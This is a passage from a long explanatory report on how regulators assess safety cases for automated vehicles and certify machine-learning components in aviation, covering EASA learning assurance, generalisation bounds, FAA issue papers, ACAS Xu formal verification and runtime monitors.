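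China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country had based a national regulation on the draft global technical regulation and added more detailed provisions. A month earlier, China's industry ministry had approved the country's first two Level 3 cars for use on limited stretches of road in Beijing and Chongqing.

### Flexibility and the missing pass mark

Supporters of safety cases argue that a fixed test suits only the designs it was written for. A cut-in test is useful for a car on a motorway, but an authority would learn little from it about a slow delivery vehicle with no one inside. With a safety case, the maker of a new kind of vehicle can propose evidence that suits it without waiting for regulators to rewrite the rules. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft UN rules because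 they focus on performance rather than prescribing a design.

The drawback is that nobody has defined how safe a car must be to pass. The carmakers' association pointed out that the draft gave neither a baseline for the "competent and careful" driver nor a method of comparing a car with one. It quoted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". Under the draft guidance, makers should explain how they interpret "competent and careful", and no approach is presumed better than another, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. One maker might use a response model like the one in Regulation 157 and another might compare crash rates with those of sober drivers, so their cars could both satisfy the rule yet differ considerably in safety.

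Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because if one country's authority accepts a left turn with a margin of half a second, the other countries that apply Regulation 185 would normally have to accept the car as well. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval.

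Agreeing on a number would not settle the debate. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that regulators should weigh legal and ethical questions as well as the overall balance of harm. For example, a fleet could have fewer crashes overall than human drivers but injure more people in wheelchairs.

One response is to give regulators a fixed list of questions to put to every applicant. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American consumer group Center for Auto Safety, includes whether the vehicle reaches a safe state if it loses its sensors or computers, and whether passengers can get out quickly if the power fails. A checklist makes it harder to overlook a subject. But most of the questions are about what the applicant has "shown", and an official still needs some way to judge that, so the checklist is closer to UL 4600 than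 to a cut-in test.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

A company writes a safety case to show that its product is safe, so its engineers may look mainly for evidence that supports that conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

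In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's case had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved when it handed the case over.

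Independent assessment is the usual remedy for this bias, since an assessor has no stake in the conclusion and can look for the missing bus or the speeding motorcycle. Both UL 4600 and the UN rules rely on it. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it too had failed to do its job properly. Nimrod is therefore evidence of the danger of weak assessment as well as of biased authors. An assessor needs enough expertise and time to find the gaps, and must be free to refuse approval.

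The UN rules go further than the Nimrod arrangements in one way, because a public authority examines the safety case after the independent reviewer does. The January draft did not specify what qualifications the reviewer needs or whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The carmakers' association wanted makers to be able to use their own staff as reviewers, provided those staff work separately from the designers, as ISO 26262 allows. It also claimed that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. The association has an interest in lighter review, but an authority used to measuring brakes and headlamps may well struggle with a safety case for a learned driving system.

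Fixed tests can make up for some of this weakness, because an assessor can see whether a car hits an obstacle without following the whole safety argument. The EU already combines the two methods for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a review of the maker's safety evidence and prescribes tests of lane keeping, lane changing and collision avoidance. One test checks that the car does not brake hard for an object it could safely drive over, so a car that passes the other tests by braking for everything would fail this one. For common manoeuvres where the correct behaviour is clear, a minimum of this kind seems better than letting each maker set its own.

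End-to-end driving networks will challenge both methods. The left-turn argument depends on separate claims about detecting a vehicle, measuring its speed and waiting for a long enough gap, but such a network may not have a separate part for each task. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group study these systems. It said that their decisions are opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of an accident are hard to find. The group has until January 2029 to submit amendments.

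## Assuring the training process for aircraft systems

A trained network gets its behaviour from data and training, so EASA expects developers to show that both were sound, as well as testing the finished software. It calls this learning assurance, which its March 2024 concept paper defines as the "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained part must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust. The concept paper is not law, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA applies the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents until formal rules exist.

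Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the aircraft to the system to the software, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirements at the same level. For learned components, EASA puts two Vs side by side to make a W. In the first V, the developer specifies the component, collects data, trains a model and tests it on an ordinary computer. In the second, the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, tests it again there and returns to system-level tests.

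### Requirements and data

The unit that goes through the W is called a constituent. For the camera that warns pilots when they have lined up with a taxiway, the constituent might include the software that crops each image, the network, and a filter that waits for several suspicious images before sounding the alert.

Engineers describe the operating conditions twice. The operational domain of the whole system includes airports, weather and time of day. The operational design domain, a term EASA reserves for the constituent, adds conditions that affect the network, such as the camera's contrast or blur from vibration. The operational design domain can also be narrower than the system's domain. If the network performs poorly in snow, the team can exclude snow, but the system then has to detect snow and alert the crew that the warning is unavailable. Because this restriction isn't in the aircraft's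 requirements, the team must report it to the engineers who do the safety assessment.

EASA does not prescribe how to write such a description. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2025) presents a table-based method for writing one and tests it on neural networks that compress the large advice tables of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. The method addresses seven of EASA's objectives, mostly about describing the system, and developers must handle the rest of learning assurance themselves.

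The operational design domain determines what data the team needs. EASA's requirements include that the data be complete, meaning they cover every part of the domain, and representative, meaning each condition appears about as often as it will in service. These two requirements can conflict. If one landing in 10,000 takes place at dusk in snow, a representative set of 100,000 images contains about ten such images, which is too few to test the network in those conditions. The team might collect several hundred more and give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

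A team can check completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Suppose the team uses six ranges for the height of the sun, five for visibility, four kinds of weather, three runway widths, ten positions relative to the centreline and five speeds. That makes 18,000 boxes. If 100,000 images fell into them at random, about 70 boxes would be empty. Adding one more condition with ten ranges would leave about 57 per cent of the boxes empty. And no list of conditions can describe every possible background in an image.

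EASA turned to a European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), for better methods. The project's interim report of 2023 offered several tools:

- Principal component analysis reduces each image to two or three numbers and plots them, so that engineers can look for clusters and gaps.
- Entropy analysis looks for regions of the data so complex that the dataset probably contains too few examples of them.
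- Similarity analysis compares one dataset with another, such as the training set with the test set.

None of these tools provides a threshold for completeness. A gap in the plot may represent a condition missing from the data or one that cannot occur, and a serious omission may not show up in two or three dimensions. EASA concluded from MLEAP's work that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement. EASA's 2024 guidance on generalisation and robustness left details open until the project finished.

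The team must also be able to trace each dataset back to its source and repeat every step that changed it. EASA would ideally like real-world test data, supplemented by synthetic images where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of safe flight.

### Training and checking the model

Before training starts, the developer records the type of model, the training algorithm, the settings and the expected performance. EASA also asks for evidence that the training is repeatable. Suppose a team trains the same network five times from different random starting weights, and four versions reach 99 per cent accuracy but the fifth reaches 93. The next time the team retrains, it may get a worse result by chance. The developer should also check how sensitive the training is to changes in the data, such as a few wrong labels.

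The team uses the test data only after training is finished. If the network fails, it may need more training images or different settings, but by then the team knows which test images it failed on. EASA warns that retraining may make the test set invalid, so the team may have to collect a new one.

The tests should cover stability and robustness as well as average accuracy. A stable network gives much the same answer despite small disturbances in normal use, such as camera sensor noise. To check robustness, testers try fog and snow at the edge of the domain, inputs from outside it, and adversarial inputs, which are images altered just enough to cause a wrong answer. Optimisation software can search for adversarial inputs, and the developer can then add them to the training data.

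EASA sees promise in formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, but notes that they still appear to prove robustness only locally. For example, an engineer might prove that changing every pixel of one taxiway photograph by up to one shade of grey cannot change the network's answer, but the proof would not extend to a photograph of the next taxiway.

### A limit on errors not yet seen

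In one of its objectives, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can perform in service than in development. The classic kind comes from 1971 work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat sheet have a VC dimension of 3 because a line can separate three well-placed points into any two groups, but no arrangement of four points allows this.

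For n training examples and a VC dimension of d, EASA gives this bound on the gap between the error rate on the training data and the true error rate:

gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, 5 per cent in the table below.

| Model family | VC dimension | Training examples | Maximum gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 10 | 100,000 | 3.2 |
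| Image network | 1 million | 1 million | 83 |
| Image network | 1 million | 100 million | 23 |
| Image network | 1 million | 124 billion | 1 |

A million is a reasonable VC dimension for an image network, because a deep network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights. In the second row, the bound guarantees only that a network with no errors on its million training images will be wrong at most 83 per cent of the time in service. Collecting enough images for the gap of one percentage point in the last row would take a camera almost 400 years at ten images a second.

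The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible mixture of inputs and every model in the family, including models that have only memorised their training images. Networks trained on real photographs usually do far better, but the formula does not take this into account. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large to use for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data. It cites a 2020 study it did with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. EASA does not rule out sharper bounds in future.

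Meanwhile, a developer can calculate a bound from the test data, which does not depend on the model's complexity. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

gap < √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

for n independent test images. With 10,000 images and the same 5 per cent, the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points for a network of any size. If the network got 1 per cent of the test images wrong, its true error rate is therefore probably no higher than 2.2 per cent, and an exact calculation tightens this to about 1.2 per cent. EASA notes the drawback that the developer needs a large test set on top of the training set.

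Meeting the objective therefore depends again on statistical testing, which has the drawbacks described earlier. Both bounds also assume that the data resemble real use, so EASA treats the data's completeness and representativeness as a precondition.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers usually train models on large processors that would not suit an aircraft. To make a trained model fit the aircraft's hardware, they freeze its weights, remove the parts needed only for training and translate it into another format. They may also store each weight less precisely (quantisation) or delete weights that contribute little (pruning).

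These changes can alter the network's answers. Suppose developers round weights between –1 and 1 to the nearest 1/127. Each weight changes by at most 0.004. When the network adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, each equal to 1, the rounding errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.07. An error of that size is harmless if the network scores "runway" three points above "taxiway", but it could reverse the answer if the two scores are almost equal. EASA treats changes that affect behaviour as part of the learning process, so the developer must verify the altered model with the test data. Later changes may affect the outputs only within a tolerance set in advance.

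The conversion can change a network's outputs without changing its accuracy score. If the original and converted networks each get 9,900 of 10,000 test images right, the converted one may still misclassify 50 images that the original got right and correct 50 of the original's errors. Engineers therefore need to compare the outputs image by image. EASA expects that they will also need special methods, such as formal methods, to show that the conversion preserved the model's other properties.

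DO-178C applies again at this stage because the code that runs the network is ordinary software. Under DO-178C, a team verifies each software item against that item's own requirements. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a team can check whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one only after integration, not at the level of a single item. Graphics processors suit neural networks well, but their internal timing can vary in ways that existing hardware guidance does not cover, and EASA says they need their own guidance.

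Finally, the team connects the constituent to the cameras and the rest of the system, then tests it against the original requirements. The safety assessors receive the measured performance and may ask for a better network or a change to the system's design.

### Levels of AI and the proposed European rules

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

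| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information without a direct user or any link to a decision | Sorts stored images of runways |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Highlights the taxiway edges on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Recommends a turn |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction to help with that person's task | Steers along a route the pilot has chosen |
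| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Agrees a new route with the pilot, then steers |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Taxis by itself and alerts a remote supervisor to problems |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a person | Taxis with no supervisor |

At Level 2 the person can override the AI at any time and remains accountable for the operation. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on how severe a failure would be. A system that controls the cabin lights by itself can do little harm despite having a lot of authority, but bad advice at Level 1B could be dangerous if the crew has no time to check it.

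On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would give this approach a formal legal basis. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2, and models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) or find patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be at first. The proposal also bans safety-related systems from learning in operation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

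The NPA is general, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the rules for particular activities. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules that may change, from aircraft design to drones and pilots' licences. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

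The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. A strict reading of that position would exclude almost any neural network that interprets images. EASA asks for as much explanation as engineers, investigators and pilots each need, and accepts that some of the network's workings may stay opaque. In those cases, the developer has to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by limiting what the system can do.

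### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue completes the technical scope of its AI roadmap by adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives rewards for good results. The model's actions partly determine the situations it encounters, so the developer has to examine the training scenarios rather than check a fixed set of labelled images for completeness. A model that learns to avoid other aircraft in a simulator where they never turn suddenly may respond badly when real aircraft do.

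Symbolic AI draws conclusions from a knowledge base of written facts and rules. Unlike in an ordinary program, nobody writes out each chain of reasoning in advance. One rule might forbid landing on a closed runway, and another might require landing at once when fuel is critical. Each is sensible alone, but they conflict when fuel is critical and the runway is closed, so a third rule is needed for that case. Assurance therefore has to cover the knowledge base as a whole, including gaps and conflicts between rules.

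mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the 239-page paper, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system takes the place of the watching human.

The paper also covers large language models, including ready-made ones, under strict limits on criticality. A developer who buys such a model may know little about its training data and so be unable to meet many of the data objectives for a purpose-built network. The developer has to make up for some of the missing evidence by carefully testing the model's performance.

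### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's guidance does not bind the FAA, so manufacturers want a standard that both agencies accept, as they do DO-178C. The joint committee that published the 2021 statement of concerns has been drafting one, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It covers aircraft and air traffic systems and has a W-shaped process similar to EASA's.

The draft's main unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. A constituent may contain several pieces of hardware and software, or form part of one. This boundary lets engineers keep using the existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. The new standard fits between the system and software levels and leaves DO-178C unchanged.

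At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE said that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect. The draft also sets performance thresholds and an accepted level of error, so a network can make some mistakes and still count as correct. If the requirement is to recognise 99 per cent of taxiways, for example, a network that misses one in a hundred meets it. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the system engineers chose a suitable threshold.

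The first edition covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, at DAL C or D. It leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately. The committee has deferred reinforcement learning to a second edition.

The first SAE ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. A public consultation followed from 1 August to mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but missed the June date. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have few examples to follow.

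EASA has worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it also wants the text to keep covering air traffic systems and to reflect a wide range of industry experience. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process more than on the finished network.

### The limit at DAL C

EASA's 2024 guidance sets the same ceiling for supervised learning as the draft standard, and allows unsupervised learning only at DAL D. Normal aviation practice sometimes lets designers build a critical function from independent parts, each developed to a lower level than the function as a whole. EASA does not allow this for the items inside an AI constituent, so a team could not put two DAL C networks in one constituent and claim DAL B for the pair.

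EASA says it set the ceiling because there is little operational experience with its guidance and because some of the hardest objectives have no accepted means of compliance at the highest levels. The committee behind ED-324 says its own limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. DO-178C and its earlier editions have been in use for decades, but nobody yet knows how often a network developed through the W-shaped process fails in flight.

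Testing cannot easily replace that experience. Airliners also have targets for less serious failures, usually at most one major failure in 100,000 flight hours and one hazardous failure in 10 million. Under the zero-failure formula, supporting the target for major failures would require 300,000 hours without one, which is feasible for a fleet. Supporting the target for hazardous failures would require 30 million hours.

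The uses within the limit are mostly warnings and advice. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names alerts about running off the end of the runway as a likely first application, followed by the detection of other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, have more ambitious uses in mind, including finding casualties in difficult conditions, recalculating a safe path around an unexpected obstacle, and more automation in demanding phases of flight. A search camera could probably stay within the limit, but a system that steers a helicopter around a power line could not, because a wrong turn near the ground may kill everyone on board.

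Critics of the limit can argue that it is based on the harm a system might cause, without accounting for the harm it prevents. Suppose rescue helicopters flying low in poor visibility crash into something ten times per million hours. An automatic system prevents nine of those ten crashes but causes one crash every 10 million hours. The total falls from 10 crashes per million hours to 1.1, yet EASA would not currently accept the system because it would need DAL A.

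Evidence for such a benefit would also be easier to obtain than evidence that the system meets the catastrophic-failure target. If the system prevents nine crashes per million hours, it does more good than harm as long as it causes fewer than nine. Showing that would take about 330,000 hours without a crash caused by the system, compared with 3 billion hours for the usual target. However, the argument works only where flying is already fairly dangerous, and airliners have far fewer accidents for a network to prevent. The benefit would also shrink if operators responded to the system by sending helicopters out in worse weather.

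Proposed Issue 03 partly reflects this argument. As mefby describes it, a system that makes operations demonstrably safer overall could qualify for a reduction of one assurance level if an EASA board approved. Developers could gather evidence in "shadow operations", where the system runs alongside normal flying. If EASA applied its ceiling after the reduction, some functions that now need DAL B would become possible. The rescue helicopter would still be excluded, because the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures.

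A ceiling based only on severity also applies equally to all networks, including the simple numerical ones that Cofer thought could reach DAL A. A limit that also reflected what engineers can prove about each network would allow the simple ones at higher levels first. EASA says it will revisit the current limit as experience grows.

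## Evidence about the trained network itself in aviation

EASA wants to see how a developer collected the data and trained the network. The FAA gives more weight to the finished network, which runs on the aircraft. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief scientific adviser on AI, explains the engineering logic in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, arguing that a component's requirements come from the system around it, whatever method the developer uses to build it, and that verification should not depend on the method either. For example, if a taxiway warning has to catch 99 per cent of wrong line-ups, a trained network and a hand-written program should face the same test.

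### One application at a time

The FAA has not written general rules for trained models. In its July 2024 roadmap, the agency doubts that a single guideline would work, because AI has so many uses in aviation and nobody has much experience of assuring it. Instead, a company brings a project to the FAA, and the two agree in an issue paper on what evidence the project needs. After several similar projects, the FAA plans to set out whatever has proved stable in a position paper on that kind of use. Advisory circulars, which are guidance for the whole industry, would come later. The roadmap scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 and gave no date for the circulars.

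According to the roadmap, early projects will probably use three kinds of network: those that replace a slow calculation, those that recognise something in an image, and those that perceive an aircraft's surroundings. The first kind is by far the easiest to check because engineers can run the original calculation to get the right answer for any input, whereas somebody has to supply the right answer for an image.

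### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics, listed by Bezzecchi and colleagues, that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements. The invented examples below concern a network that estimates how much fuel an airliner will burn in an hour of cruise, given its weight, its altitude and the air temperature.

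| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model | On those flights, the estimates are within 10 kg of the true figure on average. |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The domain covers weights from 45 to 75 tonnes. At 90 tonnes, the network still gives a believable figure, which is wrong. |
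| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, the average error is 25 kg. |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Engineers are 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 estimate in 1,000 is wrong by more than 100 kg. |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A temperature reading that is 1 °C too high changes the estimate by 5 kg. |
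| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The data include no flights between 60 and 65 tonnes, so they are incomplete. |

Precision and expected error are most useful together, because a network that had memorised its data would have excellent precision but a large expected error. The confidence figure comes from the zero-failure formula, and reaching it would require about 3,000 independent new flights without an error above 100 kg.

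The FAA expects each applicant to turn the six characteristics into requirements for its own system, then show that the deployed system meets them. The applicant therefore proposes the numerical limits, which depend on how the system is used. For example, an average error of 25 kg might be fine for choosing an altitude but too large for deciding whether the aircraft can reach a distant airport.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function

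Collins has taken a network through this process and described the work publicly. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to a pilot. Collins used a compact neural network for this function to replace an existing algorithm that needs a lot of computing.

According to Evans's report on the panel, Kyle Ford of Collins said that the goal was to test the certification path itself and that the company worked with the FAA for more than a year. The function offered pilots nothing new. Collins chose one at DAL D, where the network only makes recommendations and a pilot can ignore a poor one. This let Collins and the FAA work out what evidence a network needs with little risk to flights.

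Collins began with a white paper, which contained:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it should work;
- the data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

The FAA then approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which records how this kind of evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's published minimum standards for equipment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, being one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

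An approved issue paper is an agreement on a means of compliance, which sets out what Collins has to show. Before selling the function, Collins still has to produce the evidence for a finished product and get that product authorised. Somebody then has to get approval to install it in an aircraft. The agreement also offers little guidance on harder cases, such as a network that detects runways, because Collins could compare its network with the algorithm it replaced and a runway detector has no such algorithm to compare with.

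### Approvals so far

As of early December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced approving a safety-critical learned component or the Collins function. While the most likely first product was still under review, AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners, wrote that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation.

That product came from Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on generalisation bounds. The system uses cameras to spot other aircraft and alerts the pilot. Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021 and received an FAA issue paper and the equivalent EASA document in April 2022. At that time it planned to have the system certified to DAL C in 2023, followed by emergency automatic landing, at DAL B, in 2024.

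AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June 2025 that the two agencies had completed two of their four audits and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's framework would allow a first certification of an AI assistant in 2025. Neither certification happened on schedule. In September 2026, when companies demonstrated cockpit AI in Cologne, AVweb described EASA as still moving towards requirements for particular fields of aviation.

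As the first applicant, Daedalean had to help invent the certification method as well as follow it, and it was doing so with two agencies at once. These delays are therefore not evidence that the networks are unsafe.

### Tables, networks and ACAS Xu

The most studied networks in aviation are based on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. These networks have never been in a certified product.

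The standardised ACAS X systems use lookup tables, not neural networks. An optimisation program used a model of how aircraft move to score each possible piece of advice in each situation in advance. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best score. The FAA's roadmap describes this development as machine learning, so readers can easily assume that a neural network is on board.

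The tables for ACAS Xu take up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores in the tables, which reduced the storage to a few megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network gives a score for each of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

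A network of this kind gives an answer for every point between the table's entries, and nobody can test every point. Julian (2019) objects to simulation for the same reason in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, since it covers only a finite number of encounters. Formal verification avoids the problem by proving a property for a whole region of inputs at once.

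### How a solver checks every input in a region

The three-unit network described earlier is small enough to verify by hand. Its output, a + b – 5c, should be within 1 metre of the aircraft's distance from the centreline for every position x from –10 to 10. A solver searches for a counterexample, meaning a position where the output is further out than that. Each unit is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to a simple formula:

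- From –10 to 0, only b is on. The output is –x, which is correct.
- From 0 to 8, only a is on. The output is x, which is also correct.
- From 8 to 10, a and c are on. The output is x – 5(x – 8), or 40 – 4x. This is more than 1 metre too low when 40 – 4x < x – 1, which means when x is greater than 8.2.

The solver would return a position such as 9 as a counterexample. If engineers then limited the network to positions between –10 and 8.2, the solver would find none. That would prove the property for every position in the range, including those no test had tried.

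Three units have only eight combinations of on and off. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to avoid checking most of them. It can rule some out by finding units that cannot switch between on and off within the region. For example, c is always off when x is between –10 and 8. The solver can also calculate bounds. For x from –10 to 10, a and b each lie between 0 and 10 and c lies between 0 and 2, so the output must lie between –10 and 20. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because they allow for a and b both being large, which never happens. Dividing the range into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds.

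Here is one of the properties that researchers have checked on the ACAS Xu networks. Suppose that

- the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- it is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from one's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is coming almost directly the other way;
- one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's is at least 960.

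Then "clear of conflict" must never have the best score.

In 2017 a solver called Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which the researchers checked the property. It also found inputs that made some networks violate other properties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls this work foundational.

The property is only limited evidence that the system is safe. At these speeds, two aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second, too late for any turn to help. The property rules out absurd advice in that situation, but a safe system also has to give the right advice earlier and keep giving it as the aircraft move.

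Julian's study used Reluplex and a similar tool, ReluVal, to find what advice the networks could give in each region, then combined this with limits on how the aircraft can move to work out every way an encounter could develop. For systems inspired by ACAS X, it proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice could be safe. The proofs depend on those movement limits. When the study allowed the aircraft to move more freely, it found potentially unsafe encounters. Changes to the scoring, such as making the system alert more readily, could restore the guarantee.

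Another option is to keep a small conventional table, called a "safety net", for inputs where the network's advice differs from that of the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks by design. The idea suits collision avoidance because engineers already have the original table to compare the network with.

### How far the proofs scale

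Checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. In the worst case, each additional neuron can double the work. *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, puts the practical limit for exact verification at a few thousand neurons and concludes that the method cannot be applied to modern large networks.

The difficulty also depends on the size of the region, so a single figure is too simple. Solvers in the annual competition for neural network verification have handled much larger image networks, but only for tiny changes to individual images. Neither result provides a proof that covers every approach to every runway.

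Even an unlimited solver would not help much with runway detection, because somebody has to write down the property to be checked first. In collision avoidance, "straight ahead and coming towards us" is a range of numbers, but images of a runway or taxiway have no such description in pixel values. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network trained to detect aircraft that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor mounting has a similar triangular shape. To add the requirement "do not report traffic cones", a developer would have had to anticipate this kind of mistake.

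In principle, engineers could put a mathematical model of the camera in front of the network. The inputs would then be conditions such as the aircraft's position and the height of the sun, and the solver could check whether the network finds the runway for every combination. But the proof would cover only the images that the camera model can produce, which may not include the skid marks, puddles and animals found on real runways.

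The FAA is nevertheless studying perception at the highest design assurance level (DAL A). The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a research report by GE, uses the Overarching Properties framework. A developer must argue that the written requirements describe what people want (intent), that the system meets them (correctness), and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The third unit in the small network fails on innocuity, because no requirement called for it and it hides the aircraft's true position. The roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Darren Cofer of Collins told a panel covered by Aerospace America that AI systems are unsafe mainly through unintended behaviour. The GE report does not mean that the FAA would accept such a system.

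### Monitors with a conventional backup

If nobody can prove that a network is safe, designers can try to limit the harm it does. In a runtime assurance design, a conventional monitor checks the network in flight and switches to a conventional backup if it detects a problem. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup under DO-178C. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, told the panel in Evans's report that machine-learning modules need guardrails of this kind, and that if a model fails, the aircraft should detect the failure, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. Joby's autonomy system uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

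For such designs, the FAA asks in its roadmap whether the developer designed the monitor correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup is only a backup if it can guarantee safety.

A reasonable answer to the last question is often that the backup does less. Suppose a network guides an aircraft to a runway without radio landing aids, and the backup is to climb away. Climbing away is nearly always safe, but an aircraft that always did it would never land. This answer is weaker when the aircraft is short of fuel, because climbing away is then no longer safe.

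The first question is harder, because a monitor cannot detect every error. Suppose the monitor compares the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with satellite navigation, which is accurate to within 5 metres. To avoid constant false alarms, it raises an alarm only when the two differ by more than 10 metres. The network could be wrong by up to 15 metres without triggering the alarm, which is enough to take the aircraft from the centreline to the edge of a runway 30 metres wide.

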